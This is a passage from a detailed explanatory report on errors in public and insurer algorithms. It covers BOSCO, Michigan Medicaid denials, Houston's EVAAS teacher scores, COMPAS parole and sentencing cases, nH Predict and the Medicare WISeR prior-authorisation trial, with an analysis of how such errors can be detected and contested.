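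Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* describes the ruling as preventing the state from using intellectual property to block public scrutiny. The judgment is somewhat narrower, because the court weighed the interests in this particular case. A court might decide differently about a program that detects benefit fraud if publishing its rules would help people evade them. The ruling still goes further than the EU Court of Justice's judgment in CK's Austrian case, which did not necessarily require the credit agency to disclose its full algorithm.

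Published accounts of the ruling do not make clear whether the ministry has since handed over the complete code, or which version. The ministry could have corrected BOSCO after 2018, so error-free code from 2025 would not prove that a refusal in 2018 was right. To check an old refusal, Civio would need the code in use when the decision was made, along with any settings, such as income limits, that the program stored separately.

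The Supreme Court decided only whether Civio could have the code, not whether BOSCO had errors or whether any household was entitled to a discount. A family that lost money would still have to contest its own refusal. An error in the code would be strong evidence if the family's details showed that the error applied to them.

### Three ways to find a coding error

One way to check whether software misapplies the rules is to run it on cases with a known answer. Fries did the equivalent by hand for Jacobs. Another is to compare the specification with the law, as Civio did, and a third is to read the code.

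| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing known cases | A wrong result, even if the code is secret | Errors that none of the cases triggers, and the cause of a wrong result |
| Reading the specification against the law | A legal rule that the designers left out or misunderstood | Code that does not follow the specification |
| Reading the code | The exact cause of an error, including in rare situations | Bad input data, settings stored elsewhere, or a different version in use |

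**Testing known cases** requires someone who can determine the right answer, and it cannot cover every possible case. Even if each of the 60 items in Arkansas had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Random samples often miss rare errors. If an error affects one person in 200, a random sample of 100 people has about a 61 per cent chance of including nobody affected.

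Testers can catch more errors by comparing pairs of cases that differ in one fact. If the rule gives Ruth ten more hours for cerebral palsy, but the software gives her 30 hours with or without it, the software is not counting her diagnosis. A test like this could have exposed the cerebral palsy error before Arkansas cut anyone's hours. Testers should also check both sides of every threshold, such as totals of 11 and 12.

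**Reading the specification** needs legal knowledge more than programming skill, so an organisation that helps claimants may be able to do it. It is particularly useful when officials have translated a complicated statute into rules for programmers. Lecher describes research by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, which found that in the mid-2000s coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, which denied Medicaid to pregnant women, among other things. But a perfect specification would not have helped Jacobs, whose hours were wrong because the software did not follow the intended method. The law may also be ambiguous, in which case a mismatch between it and the specification is only a disagreement about what the law means.

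**Reading the code** is the most thorough way to check rules that a test might never reach, but a reviewer still has to know what the code is supposed to do. In the Arkansas diabetes problem, the software may have followed its version of the algorithm perfectly, and a programmer who read only the code would have had no reason to think that Arkansas should have had a different version.

None of the three would have been enough in Idaho. The spreadsheet could calculate exactly as intended and still produce poor budgets, because the designers had derived the dollar amounts from defective records. The experts had to examine those records, and someone had to compare the budgets with what people needed. Eppink estimated that this testing had cost the ACLU about $50,000, far more than one claimant could reasonably spend on an appeal.

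If a claimant can show that the published rule gives her 40 hours but the software gave her 30, she should meet the triggering standard for a review, like Marta with her miscalculated ratio. The agency can then correct her hours by hand, but it needs the code to find the other people affected by the same error.

### A Medicaid refusal in Michigan

Such errors persist. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, published in July 2026, reported that Michigan's eligibility system had denied disabled people coverage or put them in programmes with much narrower benefits. The consulting firm Deloitte has run the system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million.

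Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. She qualified through Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled people with jobs. In September the state refused her application, saying she was not disabled and earned too much.

These two reasons may have had the same cause. Medicaid counts only half of some disabled people's earnings. If the limit were $2,000 a month, a disabled woman who earned $3,000 would qualify because the state would count only $1,500. But if the system did not register her disability, it would count the full $3,000 and refuse her, and correcting her payslips would not help.

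Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of the advocacy group Disability Rights Michigan, thinks this is what happened. She said the state already had all the information it needed to recognise Noon's disability. That information would then be overruling evidence, like the employment records HMRC held on British parents. Its existence does not by itself prove a coding error, since an employee could have failed to enter the information or entered it in the wrong place.

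Noon called the state, but the staff she reached knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She appealed repeatedly with Kolosova's help, paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and saw her doctor less often to save money. The state approved her application in January 2026, about five months after she applied.

Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. Neither answered detailed questions about Noon. But Michigan had changed the system in January 2025, after advocates complained that it was moving disabled people into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The system must now check every other kind of coverage first. The state maintained that the change was "not to correct system errors", though it had at first denied any problem with the plan.

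Similar failures have occurred elsewhere. In 2024 a federal judge ruled for Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries who had argued that the state's Deloitte-built system did not reliably test whether disabled people were eligible. In Texas, errors in the eligibility system led the state to remove about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, according to a federal audit that KFF Health News reported.

States are now reprogramming these systems to apply new Medicaid restrictions under a 2025 federal law. Many of the restrictions exempt disabled people, so a system could wrongly apply them to a disabled person if it fails to register the disability. Kolosova hears from two or three people a month who have had trouble with Freedom to Work. She asked Michigan officials for a meeting to find out what had gone wrong in Noon's case, but could not get one.

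## Scores that could not be recomputed: Houston teachers and the COMPAS risk tool

Private companies used secret formulas to score teachers in Houston and prisoners in New York, so someone who found a wrong entry could not work out what the score should have been. Marie Noon's lawyer in Michigan, by contrast, could compare her client's circumstances with Medicaid's published rules.

Houston's school district used such scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. New York's parole board uses COMPAS, a tool that predicts, among other things, whether a person will commit another crime. In both places, a person could prove that an input was wrong but not that it had changed the score, let alone the decision.

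### How a value-added model scores a teacher

A value-added model estimates a teacher's effect by comparing their pupils' progress in standardised tests with that of similar pupils elsewhere. Houston licensed one called EVAAS from the software company SAS. In the basic method, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described it in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), EVAAS compared the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below" average. A result from −2 up to −1 counted as "below", and anything from −1 up to 1 as no detectable difference.

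In a much simplified example, pupils across the state gain 10 points in a year. Ms Ortiz's 20 pupils gain 8 points on average, and Mr Hale's 20 pupils gain 9. The standard error is 0.9 for both teachers. But the school has listed two pupils under Ms Ortiz whom Mr Hale taught, and neither gained any points.

| | Ortiz, wrong list | Ortiz, corrected | Hale, wrong list | Hale, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
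| Pupils | 20 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Average gain | 8.00 | 8.89 | 9.00 | 8.18 |
| Difference from the state average | −2.00 | −1.11 | −1.00 | −1.82 |
| Difference ÷ 0.9 | −2.22 | −1.23 | −1.11 | −2.02 |
| Category | Well below | Below | Below | Well below |

The correction moves Ms Ortiz out of the lowest category and Mr Hale into it, although he had not contested anything. He would also need a chance to check the new list.

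A wrong test result would also alter the state average, and with it every other teacher's score. The effect on each score would usually be negligible. In a grade of 300,000 pupils, correcting one result by 30 points moves the average by 0.0001 points. But Houston calculated scores to two decimal places, so a tiny change could matter to a teacher at a cut-off.

The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay SAS again to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the new run might change everyone else's report. The district therefore did not promptly correct mistakes it found. The judge, Stephen Smith, wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

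### What Houston did with the scores

Pupils' progress made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30 per cent in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whose scores it rated ineffective. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, between 20 and 25 per cent of these teachers left.

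The district said it had never dismissed anyone on the score alone. But the teachers' union identified 12 members whose contracts, it said, the district had ended because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination hearing, so nobody tested their scores at one.

The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in April 2014, Courthouse News reported. Daniel Santos, one of the teachers who joined the suit, had won teaching awards but was rated "ineffective", according to the American Federation of Teachers. The awards are a reason to recheck his score, but they cannot show that SAS miscalculated it, because awards and test results measure different things.

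### What the teachers' expert could and could not check

Teachers received a general description of EVAAS, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching that the district attributed to them. Ms Ortiz could therefore find the two wrong names, but she could not calculate a new score because she had neither the formula nor the test results of all the other pupils in the comparison.

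The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score. SAS had not given the district the formula either, and the district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to check them.

The teachers' expert, Rothstein, had much more access to the computer code than a teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. He testified that without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, the scores would remain a "black box". This was evidence that outsiders could not find an error even if SAS had made one.

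Rothstein also accepted that there was "pretty good evidence" linking a teacher's score to that teacher's effect on test results. The two statements are compatible, because a model can be informative about teachers in general even if one teacher's score was calculated from the wrong class list. Smith separated these questions by using "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data.

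### The 2017 ruling and the settlement

On 4 May 2017 Smith refused to dismiss the claim that Houston had denied teachers procedural due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the loss of their jobs. The teachers could take this claim to trial but had not yet won it.

He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory had destroyed the samples. An appeals court ruled that the controllers should have had the chance to arrange their own tests of the samples, and that questioning the laboratory's director about its general methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had an even better argument, because drug tests detect a physical substance by a widely accepted method, whereas researchers still disagreed about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness.

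Houston replied that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith answered that a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different category. Houston also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith found it hard to believe that an officer would ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers.

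The district's lawyers said that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, and did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that people cannot check, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Houston might therefore have to stop using the scores to dismiss people.

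Smith rejected the teachers' other claims:

- **Irrationality.** The teachers argued that the scores were biased and unstable, and had no rational connection with good teaching. Smith ruled that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even ones that achieve little.
- **Vagueness.** The teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and roughly how EVAAS worked, which was enough notice even if the scores were prone to error.
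- **Equal protection.** The teachers alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the scores. Smith did not think this amounted to unequal treatment of different groups.

The district denied the allegation that supervisors lowered ratings to match scores. If they did, a lowered rating could not serve as independent evidence that the score was right.

The parties settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* (2017) reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using the system. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.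 No appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning, and the teachers had not asked for damages.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, later became part of equivant. An official fills in a questionnaire from the person's file and an interview, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10 for several kinds of risk. Northpointe treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

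Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him over an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. By 2016 he had spent 26 years in prison in New York, where he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone ten years without a disciplinary offence. That July the parole board refused to release him and mentioned his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

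Rodríguez found the problem in question 19, which asked the official, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" His assessor had ticked "yes". The question calls for an opinion, so no document could settle it, but his clean record was strong evidence against the answer. He also found that assessors had ticked "no" for men who had been violent within the past two years, and those men had low misconduct scores.

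Without the weights, he could not calculate what his score would have been with a "no", so he asked prisoners with similar backgrounds to show him their forms. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. Another prisoner had his assessment redone with that answer changed from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1.

The second comparison was close to a what-if query because only one answer changed. It showed that question 19 could matter a great deal, but it did not prove that Rodríguez's own score would fall by seven points. The effect of one answer may depend on the others, and a small change in the underlying total can move someone several points on the scale. This is why the man whose answers otherwise matched Rodríguez's was useful.

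In September 2016 the coordinator responsible for Rodríguez's assessment agreed in writing that the answer "should be changed" and that the original assessment should not go to his next hearing. Nobody produced a new one. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, but in January 2017 he went before the parole board with the same score. The board granted him parole anyway, and he left prison in May.

Wexler gave a bleaker account in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), writing that he could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it. The coordinator's letter suggests that he did persuade someone, but that this was not enough to change the score.

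The wrong answer may have affected the board's decision in July, even though he was later released. The board may have given the score less weight in January, or his account of himself may have outweighed it. It is also uncertain whether the board would have released him six months earlier with a score of 1. To establish that, he would have needed to know how the board weighed the score against everything else.

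### When a wrong answer changes the outcome

Suppose a simple risk tool adds up points and classes anyone with 7 or more as high risk. It gives a prisoner called Daniel 8 points. His form correctly records a first arrest at 16 and a conviction for violence, but wrongly records disciplinary problems in prison. The table shows two sets of weights that would each produce his score.

| Answer | Weights A | Weights B |
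|---|---|---|
| First arrest before 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Conviction for violence | 2 | 3 |
| Disciplinary problems (wrong) | 4 | 1 |
| **Score with the error** | **8: high risk** | **8: high risk** |
| **Corrected score** | **4: not high risk** | **7: high risk** |

Daniel's disciplinary record proves the error under either set of weights, but the error changes his risk category only under weights A. He cannot tell which weights apply, because his form and score would be the same under both.

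Now suppose another prisoner's score drops from 8 to 4 when an official corrects the same answer and nothing else. If the tool only adds points, that rules out weights B, and Daniel can show that his own score should be 4. Rodríguez tried to do roughly this without knowing how COMPAS was structured.

Even if Daniel had scored 4, the board might have refused him parole because of the seriousness of his crime. He therefore has to prove that the answer was wrong, that it changed the score, and that the score changed the decision.

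The proven error should be enough to trigger a review, since Daniel cannot find out the weights himself and the authority can simply run the form again. If he had to prove the error's effect first, his right to a review would depend on information that only the vendor has. To overturn the refusal, though, someone needs to know that effect, or the board has to decide again with the corrected score.

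### *State v. Loomis* and the right to check the inputs

Wisconsin's highest court required less of the authorities than Smith did in Houston. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report attached to his presentence file rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

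Loomis argued that he could not verify the score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times and that he had returned to custody while on parole at least five times. He could check these answers against his record and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong.

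That would have let Loomis find an arrest recorded in error, as Rodríguez found the wrong tick, but not work out what his score should have been without the error. Checking the answers also leaves out part of the calculation, because COMPAS compares each person with a reference group. Someone whose answers put him in the top fifth of one population might be near the middle of another. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

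The justices attached conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
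- the scores identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many people from minorities as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings may lead a judge to give the score less weight, but they do not help a defendant correct it. A judge who reads that the weights are secret still does not know whether a wrong answer added one point or four.

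Loomis also lost because the court thought the score had not mattered. The sentencing judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Loomis's criminal history and the seriousness of the offences support the judge's statement. But a judge defending his own sentence is not an ideal witness on what influenced it, and at sentencing he had named the risk assessment as one of his reasons.

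Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had ruled unanimously for COMPAS. All the justices agreed on the result, but two added reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". At the hearing, neither side's lawyer could answer many of the justices' questions about COMPAS, and the court had refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to explain the tool. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

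Smith knew of the Wisconsin decision and described the score there as a "non-determinative factor". That distinction is probably the best way to reconcile the two rulings. Houston had set targets for removing teachers with low scores, whereas the Wisconsin justices believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Courts can apply the distinction only if they can tell how much a score influenced a decision, which is difficult when the decision-maker gives several reasons.

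### The vendors' case for secrecy

A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, and unlike a patent, it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same method independently. Vendors argue that if courts made them disclose their formulas, companies would invest less in new tools or stop selling them to governments. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, told courts that showing his source code to defence experts would let others copy it and could ruin his company.

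The risk is real, but some competitors accept it. According to Washington Monthly, the makers of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, claim 54 per cent of the US market and let defendants inspect its code under a confidentiality order. STRmix's developer said the business depended mainly on training and support. The producers of HunchLab, which forecasts where crimes will occur, used open-source code and disclosed all its input variables.

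Secrecy is also harder to justify if a public formula works equally well. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A prisoner could check all four and repeat the calculation by hand.

### Protective orders and independent recalculation

Wexler proposes protective orders, under which a court lets named lawyers and experts see confidential material and punishes them if they disclose it. Like the European procedure of showing secrets to a judge or regulator, this allows scrutiny without publication. Civil courts already use such orders when companies sue one another.

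The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied this approach to COMPAS in *Flores v. Stanford*. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children argued that the parole board relied on a tool that might count their youth against them. In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the models for two of its risk scales and the data on its reference group, but only lawyers and approved experts could see them.

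Northpointe then objected to the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She had tried to work out the COMPAS formula from outside and had said the company should go out of business. Northpointe said giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The court found her comments troubling but let her see the material. She had never worked for a competitor, had promised under oath to obey the order, and would damage her career by breaking it. The plaintiffs' lawyers already had the files but could not understand them without her.

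The order has limits for someone in Rodríguez's position. The lawyers may not discuss the material with their own clients, and the two scales predict new crimes, not misconduct in prison. The plaintiffs also had to litigate for three years to get the order. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* reports that the case was in mediation in May 2023 and lists it as ongoing. That month, Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, was still criticising the parole board's use of COMPAS for its lack of transparency, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

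Independent recalculation would be quicker when only an input is disputed. The prison could correct the answer, run the form again and give the board both scores. This should be easy with COMPAS, because correcting one prisoner's form does not change anyone else's score. New York had already done it for the man whose score fell from 8 to 1. An outside expert would still have to test the software occasionally, because a rerun repeats any fault in the formula.

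In Houston, a proper recalculation would have needed the software and the corrected records of every pupil in the comparison. An independent expert could have held both under a protective order and rerun the analysis when a teacher proved an error. The district would have had to pay for this and deal with other teachers, like Mr Hale, whose scores fell as a result. It could have reduced the cost by collecting corrections before the annual run, when a wrong class list is still easy to fix.

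Stewart's what-if queries would not require anyone to see the formula. Rodríguez could have learned from a single query on question 19 what he had to piece together from other prisoners' forms. The vendor would want to limit the number of queries, because if a tool only adds points, someone who changes one answer at a time can eventually work out every weight.

Stewart also compared 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart warns, these figures probably exaggerate the value of access, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for those who already have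 a good case.

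## Health care refused with the help of AI in the United States

Glenn Rodríguez had months in prison to compare his form with other people's, but a patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing care has to leave the facility or pay for each further day herself while she contests the decision.

Many such disputes concern Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The government pays doctors and hospitals for each service in Original Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the cover. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. They made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, compared with fewer than 400,000 in Original Medicare, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where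 It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

### How an average stay can become a limit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

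The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay) the patient will need.

If ten earlier patients with similar injuries needed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 26 and 30 days of care, their average of 17 is a reasonable prediction for the next such patient. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone after 17 days, it cuts off four of the ten too early, by 26 days in total. The records and the arithmetic are correct, but the insurer wrongly treats the average need of similar patients as the need of each one, much as Centrelink treated people's average income as what they had earned each fortnight.

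In guidance issued in February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but cannot end post-acute care on the prediction alone. The insurer has to reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool override doctors' judgement. Potter describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day prediction, 1 per cent is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an employee's average, short stays could offset long ones, but an employee with several slow-healing patients would still miss it.

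When the families sued, UnitedHealth responded that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide for carers and families, and said the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

The company's records could be used to test this answer. If the tool was only a guide, the dates when UnitedHealth stopped paying should follow patients' recorded progress. If it set the limit, many refusals should fall on or just after the predicted discharge date, even for patients whose notes still recorded a need for daily nursing. The notes matter because, if the predictions were accurate, many patients would have been discharged around that date anyway.

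In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The families can therefore win on this claim by showing that software made them, without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate. Potter reported that by late September 2026 UnitedHealth had also been forced to hand over internal information in the suit. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar class action.

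### What a 90 per cent reversal rate proves

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure is based on appeals, in which about 90 per cent of refusals were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed and 20 would fail. Nobody would review the other 99,800 refusals. The table gives three error rates that are each consistent with these results, assuming every appeal was decided correctly.

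| | 10% of refusals wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of wrong refusals appealed | 1.8% | 0.36% | 0.2% |
| Correct refusals | 90,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of correct refusals appealed | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Successful appeals | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Failed appeals | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last column, where patients are as likely to appeal against a correct refusal as a wrong one. Patients are probably more likely to appeal when a doctor tells them they have a strong case, which would make the true error rate lower than 90 per cent. But it could also be higher, because the sickest patients may have the best cases and the least strength to pursue them. If patients who were wrongly refused were half as likely to appeal as those correctly refused, about 95 per cent of refusals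 would be wrong.

An appeal can succeed even if the first reviewer made no mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing test result, or the insurer may have approved the claim because disputing it was not worth the time. Even if there was a mistake, the reversal does not show whether the AI tool caused it, because an employee could have misread the file.

Still, appeals can establish a minimum number of mistaken refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. By Potter's figures, patients or doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. That is over 300,000 reversals, or nearly one refusal in ten, not counting any errors among the refusals that nobody challenged.

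Measuring the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage in a 2022 report. Experts examined 250 refused prior authorisation requests from one week in June 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. The same office's 2018 report found that 75 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, a figure that members of Congress still quote, as in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The reports cover different years, but a change over time is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

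A similar sample could settle the claim about nH Predict. Clinicians would review, say, 400 refusals that followed its predictions, using the records available at the time and without knowing the predicted stay or the result of any appeal. If they found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15 per cent, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. They could then check whether the errors were concentrated among patients who had reached the end of their predicted stay.

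The figures insurers now publish cannot replace this. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that insurers had to post their 2025 approval and denial rates by 31 March 2026, but that these rates combine all medical services except prescription drugs. Readers cannot see separate rates for rehabilitation and scans, or distinguish refusals that involved AI from the rest.

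### WISeR: who decides and how vendors earn money

On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial in Original Medicare called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private technology companies review requests for 13 kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

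CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process. A doctor can either request approval in advance or treat the patient and let the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. The vendor should normally answer a request within three days. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. If the doctor provides the treatment after a refusal, the contractor that handles Medicare payments in the region rejects the claim without further medical review.

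Vendors earn money only from refusals. CMS starts with the average amount Medicare would have spent on the treatment, deducts a percentage for savings that earlier checks would have achieved anyway, and pays the vendor 25 per cent of the rest. If the treatment costs Medicare $4,000 and the deduction is 10 per cent, the vendor can earn 25 per cent of $3,600, or $900. A quality score based on accuracy and timeliness can reduce this by 5 or 10 per cent, so the worst-scoring vendor would still receive $810.

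CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design. A vendor receives nothing for a refusal that is reversed, and CMS takes back anything it has already paid. The vendor gets only one payment per patient for a treatment, but bears the cost of every resubmitted request. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the trial.

These rules make a wrong refusal unprofitable if the doctor and patient persist, but the vendor keeps the $900 if they give up. The quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. A vendor with 10,000 paid refusals and a perfect score would earn $9 million. If careless reviews raised its paid refusals to 11,200 and its score fell to the lowest level, it would earn more, about $9.07 million. The threat of removal and the quality of CMS's audits therefore matter more than the 10 per cent reduction.

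CMS also has a reason to check these treatments, which its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a source of fraud and overuse that can cause patients pain, bleeding or infection. The trial leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged and excludes emergencies. A doctor who gets approval knows in advance that Medicare should pay.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance. Like the defective notice in Arkansas, this procedural fault has no bearing on whether any particular refusal was correct.

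### What the WISeR records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial and published about 1,000 pages in September. Two vendors had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and planned to approve every request until the software was ready.

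A high refusal rate is a reason to audit Virtix, but the rate would also be high if doctors often left out documents or requested treatments that Medicare does not cover. The refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of Virtix's accuracy, and so are automatic approvals.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a further 800 pages of records in October. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the letters among them in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that providers had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that there were "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance.

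Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. The letters show that some doctors had no written reasons to respond to, though Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The *Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office adds evidence of delay from a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

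Less is known about the human review. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports CMS's assurance that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, and EFF's doubt that they have enough time and authority to override the software. As with Uber's risk team, records of what reviewers did are stronger evidence than a rule requiring review. In a separate suit, plaintiffs allege that Cigna's system let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second, too fast for anyone to read a file.

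PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reported approval rates in Texas of 62 per cent at first submission and 84 per cent after physician review, so more than half of the requests that failed at first were approved later. This suggests that the later review was more than a formality, but not that the vendor was right to refuse the remaining 16 per cent. Abe Sutton, the CMS official in charge of such trials, said the agency had expected approval rates to differ early on from those in Medicare Advantage.

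In June 2026 members of Congress wrote to CMS asking for the appeal and reversal rates and for the share of refused requests that Medicare eventually paid for (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would help, but the results of CMS's audits would be better evidence if the auditors drew their cases at random. The trial's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December.

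### What a patient needs for an appeal

Imagine that Irene, 78, has back pain that spreads down one leg. Her doctor requests a steroid injection. In this simplified example, Medicare requires four weeks of physiotherapy first, and the vendor refuses the request because it sees no evidence that she has had any.

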